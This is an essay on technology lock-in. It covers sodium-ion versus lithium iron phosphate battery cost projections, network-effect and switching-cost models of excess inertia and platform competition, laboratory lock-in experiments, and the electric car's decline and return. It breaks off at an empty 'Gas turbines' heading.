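Batteries are a good case for studying a race between improving technologies, because owners gain little when other people use the same kind. The incumbent's advantage lies mainly in its factories, suppliers and accumulated experience. The price of lithium-ion batteries has fallen by more than 97 per cent since they went on sale in 1991. At a learning rate of 21 per cent, a fall that large takes about 15 doublings of cumulative output.

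Sodium-ion batteries work much the same way but use sodium, which is far more abundant than lithium. Sodium ions are larger and heavier, so a battery of the same weight usually stores less energy. Laboratories have worked on the technology since the early 1980s, and the first car to use it appeared in China in late 2023. Sodium-ion batteries compete mainly with lithium iron phosphate (LFP), the cheaper type of lithium-ion battery found in most affordable electric cars.

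Yao and colleagues compared the likely prices of sodium-ion and LFP cells. *Nature Energy* published their study in 2025 as *Critically assessing sodium-ion technology roadmaps and scenarios for techno-economic competitiveness*, and the figures here come from the 2024 preprint. They argue that an ordinary learning curve is too optimistic because it lets costs approach zero, while a battery can't cost less than its minerals. For each material in the cell, they therefore use

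price = (P − M)·(x/x₀)^(−b) + M′

where P is the material's present price, M is the present cost of the minerals in it, M′ is their future cost, and x/x₀ is the growth in total output. Experience reduces only the part of the price above the cost of the minerals. If minerals make up half the price, a doubling of output at a 20 per cent learning rate lowers the total by 10 per cent.

Yao and colleagues also model how much of each material a cell needs per unit of energy stored. Better design has reduced that amount over time, which explains why lithium-ion cells became cheaper with experience faster than any of their materials did. They expect LFP cells to reach about $51 per kilowatt-hour by 2030 if lithium costs just under $22,000 a tonne, and about $45 if it costs $10,500.

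One study modelled 6,048 scenarios with different sodium-ion battery designs, mineral prices, sales growth and learning rates. It defines price parity as at least a 20 per cent chance that sodium-ion is cheaper than lithium iron phosphate (LFP), and price advantage as a chance above 80 per cent. Sodium-ion reaches parity by 2030 in more than 40 per cent of scenarios. In 2,522 of the 6,048 scenarios, about 42 per cent, it does not gain a price advantage before 2050.

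If the price of lithium rises to about $50,000 a tonne by 2027 and stays there, more than 55 per cent of the sodium-ion designs gain a price advantage before 2035. If it stays around $10,000, practically none do without a disruption to the supply of graphite or another material that only lithium-ion needs. In one example, sodium-ion gains its advantage in 2047, but a permanent rise in graphite prices from 2027 brings that forward to 2038. The two price curves are almost parallel, so a small shift in either moves the crossing point by years.

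Improving the design of sodium-ion batteries lowers their price much more than selling more of them does. In the study described in Stanford University's *Sodium-ion batteries need breakthroughs to compete* (2025), moving from the slowest to the fastest sales growth made little difference to price, while storing more energy per kilogram and removing nickel made a lot. William Chueh, one of the study's senior authors, says of the learning curve that "it isn't enough on its own". Laboratories can make these design improvements, so sodium-ion is not caught in the usual trap of needing high sales to become cheap enough to sell.

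But the study can't show that sodium-ion would win buyers, because Yao and colleagues set its sales independently of its price. Even their most cautious scenario has sodium-ion supplying all new stationary storage by 2040. They also assume that lithium-ion factories can immediately make sodium-ion batteries at high yields, and they leave out the next generation of lithium-ion designs. Because they chose these assumptions as a best case for sodium-ion, the 2,522 failures are more telling.

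Other researchers are more hopeful about sodium-ion. A separate cost study, summarised in ESS News' *Sodium-ion battery cells already near lithium-ion cost parity, set to get cheaper*, estimates that sodium-ion cells are already close to lithium-ion in cost and could become cheaper in the medium term. Nykvist (2025), in *On par with lithium-ion*, concludes that sodium-ion could soon compete with LFP under a range of scenarios.

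### Sodium-ion in 2026

Sodium-ion has since improved faster than Yao and colleagues assumed in much of their study. The Chinese manufacturer CATL rates its Naxtra cell at 175 watt-hours per kilogram, according to Joule Post's *Sodium-ion Batteries Hit 175 Wh/kg and 10,000 Cycles* (2026). One of Yao and colleagues' designs starts at 134 in 2024 and reaches 174 only in 2030, after improvements to both electrodes. CATL and the carmaker Changan unveiled the first mass-production car with a sodium-ion battery in February 2026. The cells also keep about 90 per cent of their capacity at −40°C, where LFP performs poorly, so cold regions are an obvious niche.

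Sodium-ion still costs more upfront than LFP, at $229 per kilowatt-hour against $200, but has lower running costs, according to Horn (2026), which summarises a November article in *pv magazine*. The upfront gap is only about 15 per cent, although the International Energy Agency estimated sodium-ion's 2025 production at less than 1 per cent of lithium-ion's. On a plain 20 per cent learning curve, a latecomer with a hundredth of the incumbent's output would be 4.4 times as expensive. Sodium-ion's gap is much smaller partly because it can use lithium-ion's production lines and know-how.

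Lithium's price has also moved in sodium's favour, more than tripling in China in the year to July 2026, according to *Soaring lithium prices and China's mass production* (Huang, 2026). American producers, though, said their sodium batteries still cost more than LFP. In January, pv magazine's *Sodium-ion batteries now competitive in niche markets* (2026) quoted an estimate that full parity could come in the mid-2030s. By July, *Sodium batteries to cut below LFP costs in 2027* (Huang, 2026) reported a much earlier date.

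Manufacturers are now committing money to sodium-ion batteries. CATL is investing $742 million to increase output (Qi, 2026, *China’s CATL bets big on sodium-ion batteries amid lithium volatility*) and planned to put the batteries in 10,000 to 20,000 electric vehicles this year (Li, 2026, *CATL turns sodium-ion batteries into lithium hedge for EVs and grid storage*). *Sodium-ion batteries approach cost parity with LFP* (2026) reports that supply agreements across the industry cover 70 gigawatt-hours. By comparison, CATL (2026) expected total shipments of its new sodium storage system to reach 1 gigawatt-hour by the end of the year.

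CATL describes sodium and lithium as "twin foundations" of future energy storage, and analysts at Bernstein and Morgan Stanley also expect the two to complement each other. As long as lithium can become cheap again, sodium-ion is more likely to share the market with lithium-ion than to overtake it. Spencer Gore, whose start-up Bedrock Materials had worked on sodium-ion, told S&P Global (2025) that today's sodium-ion batteries can't compete on cost while lithium is abundant, even at commercial scale. If sodium-ion did take a large part of the market, demand for lithium would fall and its price would probably fall too, making LFP cheaper without any new effort by its makers.

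## How expectations, prices and owners change the outcome

In Arthur's model, buyers ignore what later buyers will do, and nobody owns the technologies they choose between. Real buyers often consider which product will have the most users in a few years, and a product's owner can sell it below cost to attract those users. Expectations and ownership can help a better latecomer, because future gains can then pay for early losses. They can also help the incumbent, whose owner has a position to defend and whose users expect it to last.

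### When everyone waits for someone else

In 1985 the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked whether users who would all gain from a new technology would actually switch to it. Their name for the failure to do so is excess inertia. Heggedal, Helland and Joslin (2016), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, give a two-person version of the model. Both people start with A. Each has a private liking for B, written θ, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. The payoffs depend on where both end up:

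| | The other person ends with A | The other person ends with B |
|---|---|---|
| Stay with A | 7 | 5 |
| Switch to B | θ | θ + 2 |

There are two rounds, and nobody who switches can go back. Someone who waits in the first round sees what the other did before choosing in the second.

A person whose θ is above 5 would like both to switch. A person whose θ is below 3 stays with A whatever the other does. Anyone else has to decide whether to lead or to wait. There is a 70% chance that the other person's θ is above 3, in which case they follow and the leader gets θ + 2. Otherwise the leader gets θ, so leading gives θ + 1.4 on average. Someone who waits gets θ + 2 if the other person leads and 7 if nobody does. At a θ of 6, leading and waiting both give 7.4 on average, so people above 6 lead, and people between 3 and 6 wait and follow. If one person's θ is 5.8 and the other's is 5.5, both would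 gain from a joint switch, yet neither goes first. Either could safely lead if they knew each other's preferences.

The opposite error, excess momentum, can occur in the same game. Someone with a θ of 6.2 switches first, and a partner with a θ of 3.3 follows to avoid being alone on A. Together they earn 13.5, against 14 if both had stayed. Both errors are rare with these payoffs. About 2 per cent of pairs, by calculation, stay when a joint switch would have paid more in total, and 1 per cent switch together when staying would have. A more common loss occurs when the pair splits, with one person on each technology, as 24 per cent of pairs do.

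Heggedal and colleagues had students in Oslo play 1,913 of these games for money, and no two students met twice. In some sessions, a person who switched alone earned only half of θ, which raises the threshold for switching first to 7.3. As predicted, among people whose best plan was to wait, about nine in ten switched after their partner had switched, and more than nine in ten stayed if their partner had stayed.

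Leading was less reliable. When θ was above 7, people led 92 per cent of the time if switching alone still paid more than staying together, but only 71 per cent of the time if switching alone was costly. A latecomer may therefore fail to find its first users even when many people would follow them. In one further session, players could first send each other a free, non-binding message about which option they would choose, and pairs who both preferred B then nearly always switched. Witt's diffusion agents, who get people to adopt together, can do some of their work in the same way, by letting users know that others want to move.

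### Newcomers and the users they leave behind

Farrell and Saloner's 1986 model has users who arrive over time and keep what they buy, while competing sellers supply both technologies. As Suleymanova and Wey (2008), in *Bertrand Competition in Markets with Network Effects and Switching Costs*, note, models of this kind can produce both excess inertia and excess momentum. A small example shows how. Suppose 1,000 people own A and will never replace it, 2,000 newcomers are about to choose, and each fellow user is worth 0.01. The calculated payoffs are:

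| B's performance gap | Each newcomer, if all choose A | Each newcomer, if all choose B | Each owner of A, if newcomers choose A | Each owner of A, if newcomers choose B | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 25 | 30 | 10 | All choose A |
| 15 | 30 | 35 | 30 | 10 | All choose A |
| 25 | 30 | 45 | 30 | 10 | All choose B |

When the gap is 15, newcomers gain 5 each by choosing B together, but each existing owner loses 20. The newcomers have no reason to consider that loss, so B can spread even when the population as a whole would be better off without it.

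When the gap is 25, B is better in total, but a newcomer who expects all the others to choose A gets 30 from A and only 25 from B. When the gap is 5, a newcomer who expects the others to choose B gets 25 from B and only 10 from A, so everyone may choose B and end up worse off than if they had all chosen A. In all three rows, whichever technology people expect to win wins. B is certain to win only if the gap exceeds 30.

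Buyers usually base their expectations on history. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, argue that if buyers reliably settled on the best deal, sellers would be under strong pressure to offer it. When buyers instead follow past market shares, established firms have little reason to offer the best deal.

### What it costs to pay the first users

Someone who expects to profit from B's success can pay early users for their trouble. Take the critical-mass example in which k, the value of a network that includes everybody, is 10 and B's performance gap, G, is 6. B then needs 20 per cent of users before others follow. When B's share is x, B is worth 6 + 10x to a user and A is worth 10(1 − x), so the person who switches at that point loses

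4 − 20x

The first person to switch to B loses 4, the person who brings its share to 10 per cent loses 2, and the person who brings it to 20 per cent loses nothing. The total losses of the first fifth of users equal 0.4 per person in the whole population, so in a market of 1,000 people, 400 units of payoff would be enough to compensate them. Once everyone has switched, each person gets 16 instead of 10, a total gain of 6,000.

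In Arthur's market nobody would make this payment, because nobody could collect the gain. An owner of B could make it by charging low prices at first (penetration pricing), then collect the gain by charging up to 6 per user later. Above 6, users would do better to return to A together.

Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro studied the effect of owners in 1986, in a model with two generations of buyers who each choose once. If only one technology has an owner, it has an advantage and may win even if it is inferior, because the owner can sell to the first generation below cost and recover the loss from the second. If both have owners, the technology that will be better later has the advantage. In 1992, Katz and Shapiro found that markets with network effects can be biased towards new technologies, although the usual worry is that they favour old ones.

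The cost of 0.4 is a minimum, and several things can push the actual cost far higher. One is that early users may take the money and leave. When B's share is 5 per cent, B is worth 6.5 to a user and A is worth 9.5, so anyone who can switch back to A will do so unless the payments continue. Keeping a tenth of the population on B costs 0.2 per head in every period.

A's owner can also respond by cutting its price, which reduces G and so raises B's minimum cost, (k − G)²/4k. If A becomes cheaper by 2, B's critical mass rises from 20 to 30 per cent and its cost from 0.4 to 0.9. The cut is expensive for A's owner, who gives up nearly 2 per head to raise B's cost by 0.5, unless it can offer the discount only to customers who are about to leave.

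Buyers' expectations make the largest difference. The calculation assumes that people switch one after another and that each sees how many have already switched. If they all decide at once and expect the rest to stay with A, they will each need 4 to switch. The cost is then 4 per head, ten times the minimum.

An article from Competition Policy International argues that when buyers expect an inferior incumbent to persist, new entrants can use adaptive prices, which depend on how many people join. In the example, B's owner could promise to make up any difference between what a user gets from B and the 10 that A provides now, so switching would carry no risk. If everyone believed the promise, everyone would switch, and the owner would pay nothing. But the promise is credible only if the owner could afford to pay when few people switch.

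Heggedal and colleagues found that policies of this sort can reduce efficiency. In their setting, it fell when they insured people who switched first but were not followed, and when they subsidised pairs who switched together. This was probably because tastes differed, so the money also encouraged pairs who were better off with A to switch. They advise policymakers to be especially careful when the benefits of the new technology are uncertain.

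### When the incumbent's owner fights back

In *Dynamic Competition with Network Externalities* (2013, final version published in 2020), Halaburda, Jullien and Yehezkel work out when a better latecomer can win against an owner who defends the market. In their model, buyers are all alike, face no switching costs and choose again every period. When prices would allow either technology to win, buyers choose the one that won in the previous period. Each owner sets a price and multiplies next period's profit by δ, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for more patient owners.

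If the market lasts one period, B wins only if its gap G exceeds k. A second period helps B, because the winner of the first can charge more in the second. With k at 10, G at 6 and δ at 0.9, B could charge 16 above cost in the second period if it had won the first, while A could charge only 4 above cost. Discounted to the first period, those margins are worth 14.4 and 3.6. A's owner is therefore willing to sell at 3.6 below cost in the first period. B has to undercut that by another 4 because buyers expect A to win, so it sells to everyone at 7.6 below cost. Over the two periods, B still gains 6.8.

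In general, B wins a two-period market if G is greater than k/(1 + 2δ). For T periods, Halaburda and colleagues show that the required gap is

k(1 − 2δ)/(1 − (2δ)^T)

With k at 10, the formula gives these values:

| Number of periods | Gap B needs if δ is 0.3 | Gap B needs if δ is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 0.02 |

If owners are impatient, B faces a substantial barrier however long the market lasts. If δ is above one half and the market lasts long enough, the better technology wins even if its advantage is tiny, because its owner would earn more from winning and so will bid more.

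This conclusion depends on everyone knowing when the market will end. With no final period, other outcomes are possible. If both firms expect A's owner to win the market back after any defeat, B's owner won't pay for a victory that would last only one period. The threat to win it back is believable because, in the example, A's owner would lose 16 per head in the period when it recaptured the market, but its earnings of 4 in every later period would be worth 36 at that time. With k at 10 and δ at 0.9, these expectations can keep out a technology that is better by up to 8.

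The opposite expectation is just as consistent. If both firms expect B to fight for the market every time, B wins it and keeps it, even if B is the worse technology by as much as 8. Patience therefore gives B's owner a reason to invest but also makes A's threat to retaliate credible. Whether a better B breaks in may depend on whether its owner believes it can keep the market afterwards.

Halaburda and colleagues also let the quality of each technology change at random from period to period, which makes the outcome unique again. The technology with the better average quality is more likely to win, especially when owners are patient, and sometimes even in periods when it is the worse one. Its owner expects to hold the market for longer and so spends more to get it. If a breakthrough puts B ahead but everyone expects A to be better on average in later years, B's owner has less reason to pay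 for the market while its lead lasts.

### How quickly buyers change their minds

In that model, a single defeat completely reverses buyers' expectations. Halaburda and Yehezkel (2019), in *Focality Advantage in Platform Competition*, allow expectations to favour one technology only in part. Ma (2026), in *Focality Dynamics and Platform Competition*, lets them shift gradually. There, α measures how strongly buyers lean towards A on a scale from 0 to 1, where one half means no bias. If A loses a period, α falls to ρ times its earlier value, and if A wins, α moves towards 1 at the same rate. Reputation or brand loyalty would make ρ high.

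The more slowly expectations change, the harder an inferior incumbent is to dislodge. In the two-period version, starting from buyers who lean entirely towards A, B wins only if G is greater than

k(1 + 2δρ)/(1 + 2δ)

When k is 10 and δ is 0.9, B needs a gap of 3.6 if expectations turn around at once, 6.8 if ρ is 0.5 and 9.4 if ρ is 0.9. A gap of 6 is enough only in the first case. B gains little from one costly victory when most buyers still expect A to recover.

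Slow-moving expectations also hurt buyers in a market that A keeps. Ma finds that the better technology's owner offers smaller discounts for fewer periods because A's advantage is hard to erode. A then has less need to keep its own price low. Economists often suppose instead that firms compete harder for a lead that lasts.

Ma's other main result is more favourable to B. If owners can spend money at the start to shift expectations, through advertising or a large launch campaign, the owner of the better technology always gains more from that spending. It may still fail, since a start-up may be unable to raise the money.

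### Why high switching costs can help a latecomer

Suleymanova and Wey find that high switching costs can prevent a monopoly. In their model, two firms sell equally good products and each customer already belongs to one of them. Some customers can switch at almost no cost, and others only at considerable cost. The outcome depends on the ratio of switching costs to network effects. This is the switching cost of the most attached customer when one firm has the whole market, divided by the value of a network that includes everyone.

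If the ratio is above 1, the firms always end up sharing the market. The leader earns more by charging its attached customers a high price than by cutting prices to win the rest, so the rival picks up the customers who can switch cheaply. If A starts with every customer and the ratio is 2, the model's formula gives A a share of 75 per cent after one period, 63 after two and 56 after three, even though B is no better.

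If the ratio is between one half and 1, a large enough lead ends in monopoly. At a ratio of 0.8, a firm with 75 per cent of customers takes the whole market at once, and a firm with 60 per cent can grow to 70, then 90, then 100. Below one half, customers switch so easily that expectations decide the outcome. Whatever the starting shares, either firm may take the whole market or the two may share it.

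High switching costs therefore protect B because of how A sets its prices, and the protection disappears if A can charge its loyal customers one price and everybody else a lower one. The firms and customers in this model also look only one period ahead, so A's owner ignores how B's growth will hurt it later. Halaburda and colleagues modeled owners who do look ahead. In a variant that replaced network effects with switching costs, they found that the better technology always wins if owners care enough about the future, because a buyer's decision to switch no longer depends on what other buyers will do.

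### Testing lock-in in the laboratory

Historians disagree about whether the QWERTY keyboard is a case of lock-in to an inferior technology, partly because they disagree about whether it is inferior. In an experiment, researchers can determine which option is better by setting the payoffs. The economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan did this in *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009), with eighty participants in groups of four. Each group chose between two platforms, meaning places or systems where people meet to deal with one another. Only one platform, usually the worse one, was available for the first five rounds, and both were available for the next ten.

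None of sixty such markets ended up on the worse platform. HKUST (2010), where Hossain worked, reports that a better platform with a higher access fee gained users more slowly but reached 90 per cent after four rounds. When the worse platform arrived second, it attracted some people as a novelty, but only for two rounds. Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of lock-in lies "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets.

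A group of four can escape lock-in easily, though. In one of their games, each player earns 7 if all four are on the worse platform and 9 if all are on the better one, after paying the access fee. A player who moves alone earns 1. But there are two types of player, like buyers and sellers, and each wants to meet the other type. Once one player has moved, either player of the other type earns 7 by following and only 2 by staying, so the critical mass is one player.

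Suppose each of the four tries the other platform one round in twenty. The chance that at least one of them does so within ten rounds is about 87 per cent. In a large market, a critical mass almost never forms by chance.

The economist Tom Bozzo (2009) objected that the experiment does not test Arthur's theory. He points out that payoffs depended on what the others chose in the same round, not on how many had ever adopted, and that every round had the same two players of each type, so the order of arrival could not matter. Bozzo goes too far in treating this as a case of constant returns, since a platform was worth more with other people on it. The experiment is closer to the critical-mass model, with a head start that affects expectations but leaves no installed base. The access fees were also fixed, so no owner could defend its platform by cutting the price.

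Bozzo thinks an experiment on Arthur's own model is feasible. The arithmetic supports this, because if the barriers were set at a lead of five, an average race would last 25 buyers.

Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated Hossain and Morgan's experiment with 48 students and got nearly the same result. For another 60 students, they raised only the payoff for a player who is on the worse platform with both players of the other type and no competitor of the same type. In the game described above, that player now earned 19 instead of 8. The change does not affect which outcomes are stable, since nobody earns this payoff when all four players are on the same platform. The higher payoff resembles the profit of the last supplier on an old system after its competitors have left but before its customers have. The table gives the better platform's average share of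 choices in the last ten rounds of the final market, calculated from their group results.

| | Worse platform had the head start | Better platform had the head start |
|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 93% | 99% |
| One payoff raised | 24% | 51% |

A head start for the worse platform thus had a lasting effect under both sets of payoffs, contrary to the earlier finding, though the effect was small with the original payoffs. These averages come from only four or five groups each. Using all the markets, Heggedal and Helland estimate the effect at 9 percentage points with the original payoffs and 11 with the raised payoff.

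The raised payoff mattered far more than the head start. Heggedal and Helland explain this by simple learning, in which people repeat whatever has paid them well. Standard theories of how groups settle on one of several stable outcomes did not explain this result. Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011) also found, in *Competing Matchmakers*, that markets tip to the more efficient platform when quality is the main difference. But Heggedal and Helland note that in one set of games from that study, where the better platform was the riskier choice, its share stayed at around 50 to 60 per cent.

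The groups that failed to agree on the better platform did not lock in to the worse one. With the raised payoff, 27 per cent of players changed platform from one round to the next in the final market, compared with 4 per cent with the original payoffs. Players could switch for free and owned no equipment that tied them to either platform, so the groups lacked much of what makes a real lock-in last.

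## Technologies that lost and later came back

In real markets, unlike in the laboratory, users own equipment and industries grow up to serve it. A few technologies have lost such a market and later won buyers back. The electric car is the best-documented example. American factories made more electric cars than petrol cars in 1900, but electric cars had largely disappeared by the end of the First World War. In 2025, they made up a quarter of the world's new car sales. Writers on lock-in also cite gas turbines, video game consoles and the DVD, although these fit less well. To compare these cases, we need to know how much better the challenger had become, how much of the incumbent's network advantage remained, where the challenger had improved in the meantime, and who paid for its return.

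### Why petrol cars won the first time

Three kinds of car competed at the end of the nineteenth century. The economic historian James Foreman-Peck, in *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car*, brings together the American census and a database of carmakers in four countries:

| | Steam | Electric | Petrol engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars made in the United States, 1900 | 1,681 | 1,575 | 936 |
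| Their average value | $682 | $1,822 | $938 |
| New American makers, 1895–1904 | 133 | 71 | 426 |
| New British makers | 20 | 20 | 294 |
| New French makers | 9 | 21 | 292 |
| New German makers | 2 | 12 | 80 |

Foreman-Peck argues that petrol won on merit. Steam cars were cheap to build but used a lot of fuel, which suited the United States, where petrol cost perhaps half as much as in Europe. European makers concentrated on the petrol engine and improved it quickly. The average speed of finishers in French road races, most of them petrol cars, rose from about 12 miles an hour in 1895 to 31 in early 1900. American firms then adopted European designs, and all but about 300 of the 21,692 cars they made in 1904 had petrol engines. Ford did not begin large-batch production of the Model T until 1908, so economies of scale can't explain the switch.

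Steam's share of new American car makers was rising between 1896 and 1898, and was 40 per cent in 1897. This weakens Arthur's account, in which petrol gained its edge over steam in those years. Foreman-Peck thinks increasing returns should have kept steam's share growing. But in Arthur's model a technology can lead for a while and still lose, as long as its lead hasn't reached the barrier beyond which every new adopter chooses it.

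Foreman-Peck also points out that steam lost in all four countries, which would happen only one time in sixteen if it had an even chance in each. But that calculation treats the four outcomes as independent, and the Americans were copying the Europeans.

In the late 1890s, electric cars needed recharging about every 16 miles, and their heavy batteries lasted two years at most. In a British comparison from 1900, an electric two-seater's costs were nearly twice those of a small petrol car, even without the electric car's depreciation. Electric cars lasted longest in American cities. They sold well in New York until at least 1914, partly because the roads outside the city were too poor for most cars of any kind.

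Two other economic historians, Josef Taalbi and Hana Nielsen, put more weight on the electricity supply. They analysed more than 36,000 American passenger car models from 1895 to 1942 in a 2021 article for *Nature Energy*, which they summarise in Scientific American's *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*. They found that electric cars cost more than petrol cars, but not relative to their performance, and that by the 1910s they averaged about 90 miles on a charge. But makers could sell them only where there was electricity, which mostly meant cities. Most American homes still had poor electricity or none in the early 1930s. Manufacturers chose their technology under the conditions of about 1900 and kept it when the grid later spread.

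Taalbi and Nielsen then simulated a country in which the grid had spread 15 or 20 years earlier, which was enough to tip the balance towards electric cars, especially in large cities. Another economic historian, Bakker (2021), reports in *Infrastructure killed the electric car* that electric cars took 68 to 79 per cent of the market in the twenty-year simulation. Taalbi and Nielsen themselves consider a divided market the most plausible alternative, with electric cars in the cities and petrol cars in the countryside and on long trips.

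The German figures support part of this explanation. In 1905 Berlin used five times as much electric power per person as London, and Foreman-Peck links Germany's relative interest in electric cars to its strong electricity industry. Calculated from the table, 13 per cent of new German makers chose electric cars, against 6 per cent in Britain. But 85 per cent of the German makers chose petrol, so cheap electricity seems to have helped electric cars without making them the favourite, at least while their range was so short. A share above two thirds therefore depends heavily on the better electric cars of the 1910s, which arrived after most makers had committed to petrol.

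The electric car's later history also shows that fixing the original problem was not enough. Electricity eventually reached nearly every American home, but petrol cars kept the market for decades afterwards. By then they had filling stations, mechanics and a large cost advantage from mass production, and batteries were still poor. *Public policy, industrial innovation, and the zero-emission vehicle* (Eisler, 2021) cites a government estimate that the owner of an electric car in 1990 would have to replace its lead-acid batteries every fifteen months, at $3,000 to $4,000 each time.

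### Six ways out

The economists Robin Cowan and Staffan Hultén asked in the mid-1990s how the electric car might return. Lock-in, they argued, came partly from other industries that had grown up around the petrol car. Cowan and Hulten (1996), in *Escaping Lock-in*, list six possible ways out, set here against later events:

| Way out | What happened |
|---|---|
| A crisis in the existing technology | Air pollution in California prompted regulation in 1990. The oil shock of 2026 came after electric cars had reached a quarter of sales |
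| Regulation | California required carmakers to sell zero-emission cars, and Europe later limited the average emissions of new cars |
| A technological breakthrough | Lithium-ion battery packs became 93 per cent cheaper between 2010 and 2025 |
| A change in taste | The evidence is weak. Many Europeans in a 2025 survey would not pay extra for an electric car |
| Niche markets | Batteries improved in portable electronics, and Norway became an early mass market for the cars |
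| New scientific results | Lithium-ion batteries replaced lead-acid ones |

Cowan and Hultén were fairly pessimistic about electric cars spreading quickly. They thought regulation might create enough niche markets for the electric car to start gaining from its own growth and become a visible part of the market. They were right about the speed, since electric cars took another 29 years to reach a quarter of sales. Regulation also came first, as they expected. But electric cars have spread much further than they predicted, mainly because of the battery.

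### How much better the battery became

The average price of a lithium-ion pack fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, after adjusting for inflation (Colin McKerracher, *New Record Lows for Battery Prices*, 2025). At those prices, a 60-kilowatt-hour battery, enough for a mid-sized car, would have cost about $88,000 in 2010 and $6,500 in 2025.

The price fell by about 16 per cent a year on average. The improvement was very large but not sudden, so the history looks more like Loch and Huberman's model, in which both technologies improve gradually, than like the one-off jump that Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar simulated. Sales have also grown gradually, by about 3.5 million cars a year since 2021.

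The average price of a battery pack rose 5 per cent to $117 per kWh in 2026, only the second annual increase since 2010, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026). Packs for electric vehicles rose only 2 per cent, to $104 per kWh. Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up*, attributes the overall increase to demand for grid storage and disruptions to trade. BloombergNEF, the research firm that produced both sets of figures, expects prices to fall again in 2027.

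Carmakers did not have to pay for the battery's early development alone, because phones and laptops gave battery makers sales, and therefore experience, at prices no ordinary car buyer would have paid. At the 2010 price, a 5-watt-hour phone battery cost about $7, which a phone buyer would hardly notice. A decade ago, portable electronics still made up nearly half of battery demand, according to Mercom India's *Global Lithium-Ion Battery Market Surpassed $150 Billion in 2025*. Electric vehicles now account for more than 70 per cent.

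The electric car's most expensive part, the battery, could improve without people buying the cars themselves, because they were buying batteries for other purposes. This answers the objection that a losing technology can't come back in a market with increasing returns because a technology nobody buys can't improve through use.

### What happened to petrol's network advantage

Electric cars make up about 5 per cent of the cars on the world's roads, so petrol and diesel cars lead by more than a billion. The advantage from that lead probably stopped growing long ago, because once there is a filling station nearby, another million petrol cars make little difference to a driver. If each car instead added a fixed amount to the value of the next one, as in Arthur's model, that amount would have to be tiny. For a buyer who chooses an electric car and thinks it worth $10,000 more than a petrol car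 before network effects, each car in the lead could be worth at most a thousandth of a cent.

Just over a third of the cars on Norway's roads are electric, so petrol and diesel cars still make up almost two thirds, about the share the incumbent held when the simulated breakthrough failed. Yet about 97 per cent of new cars sold there in 2025 were electric, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026).

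The electric car also no longer needs an entirely new network. Most homes in rich countries have electricity, and Kotilainen and colleagues (2019) note that the wiring already in buildings can support charging. The grid arrived too late to help the first electric cars. The average battery car now travels about 235 miles on a charge, compared with the 90 that Taalbi and Nielsen give for the 1910s. American drivers average about 40 miles a day, so either range would cover an ordinary day. The extra range matters mostly on long journeys, where drivers need public chargers.

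Those chargers have a network effect of their own. Delacrétaz, Lanz and van Dijk (2021), in *Technology Adoption and Early Network Infrastructure Provision*, studied electric car sales in 422 Norwegian municipalities between 2010 and 2017. They related sales to the number of chargers already in place, and separately estimated the effect of the first chargers in municipalities that had none. The first installations had a lasting and growing effect on sales, but later ones mattered less as the network grew, according to the summary from MIT CEEPR, an energy policy research centre. Building more stations also raised sales more than adding charging points to fewer stations. A government can therefore get adoption started with a modest number of well-spread chargers, without matching the filling stations one for one. Norway also gave electric cars generous tax exemptions, so chargers alone might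 do less elsewhere.

Plug-in hybrids also weaken the incumbent's advantage because, somewhat like a converter, they let drivers use both fuel stations and chargers. The IEA includes them in its electric car sales. Battery-only cars made up 65 per cent of those sales in 2025, or about 16 per cent of all new cars.

### What governments and firms paid

California's zero-emission mandate put the cost on carmakers, and Eisler notes that people often credit it with prompting the battery cars that appeared from around 2010. Europe's emission limits work similarly. When a stricter limit took effect in 2025, manufacturers cut prices and introduced cheaper models, and electric sales rose by more than 30 per cent.

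Other governments paid buyers directly. In 2025 China offered 20,000 yuan (about $2,750) to people who replaced an old vehicle with an electric car, and 15,000 yuan to those who bought a petrol one, so the extra subsidy for choosing electric was about $700. The scheme drew 11.5 million applications, nearly 60 per cent of them for electric or other "new energy" cars. Subsidies for these cars would have cost the government at most about $19 billion that year, if all the applicants had received the full amount. Much of that money would have gone to people who intended to buy an electric car anyway.

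Electric car sales often drop when government support ends. They fell by 70 per cent in New Zealand in 2024 after the government withdrew its discount, and by more than 30 per cent in Canada in 2025, partly for the same reason. In the United States, sales in the last quarter of 2025 were 45 per cent lower than a year earlier, after federal tax credits ended in September. Some buyers had brought purchases forward to beat the deadline, so these drops overstate the lasting effect. In Anthropocene's *Why did gasoline cars come to dominate the road* (2021), Nielsen warned against stop-and-go policies because they leave buyers and producers unsure whether the technology will last.

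China has come closest to a battery car market that no longer needs support. Nearly 70 per cent of the battery cars sold there in 2025 were cheaper than comparable petrol cars before any incentive, up from about half in 2021. In Germany, battery cars still cost about 20 per cent more on average. The IEA's *Electric Car Markets in a Time of Uncertainty* (2026) attributes China's position to decades of industrial policy, innovation and scale, and estimates that production costs there are about 35 per cent lower than in advanced economies.

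The same analysis shows that much of the old leaders' dominance in petrol cars did not carry over to electric ones. Manufacturers that mainly make petrol and diesel cars still account for about 98 per cent of sales of those cars, but only about 55 per cent of electric car sales. Many of the Chinese newcomers had no engine business to protect, so they had a strong incentive to promote electric cars. They also paid for part of the technology's success through a price war that has squeezed their profits.

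The reversal is still incomplete. Electric cars made up 24 per cent of world sales in the first half of 2026, and the IEA expects 29 per cent for the whole year, with more than 60 per cent in China. In 2025 they had just under 10 per cent of the American market and less than 3 per cent of the Japanese one. Norway has completed the reversal in new car sales, but in most other countries electric and combustion cars have so far only returned to sharing the market. In the IEA's scenarios, electric cars reach about half of world sales in 2035, even without new policies.

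### Gas turbines

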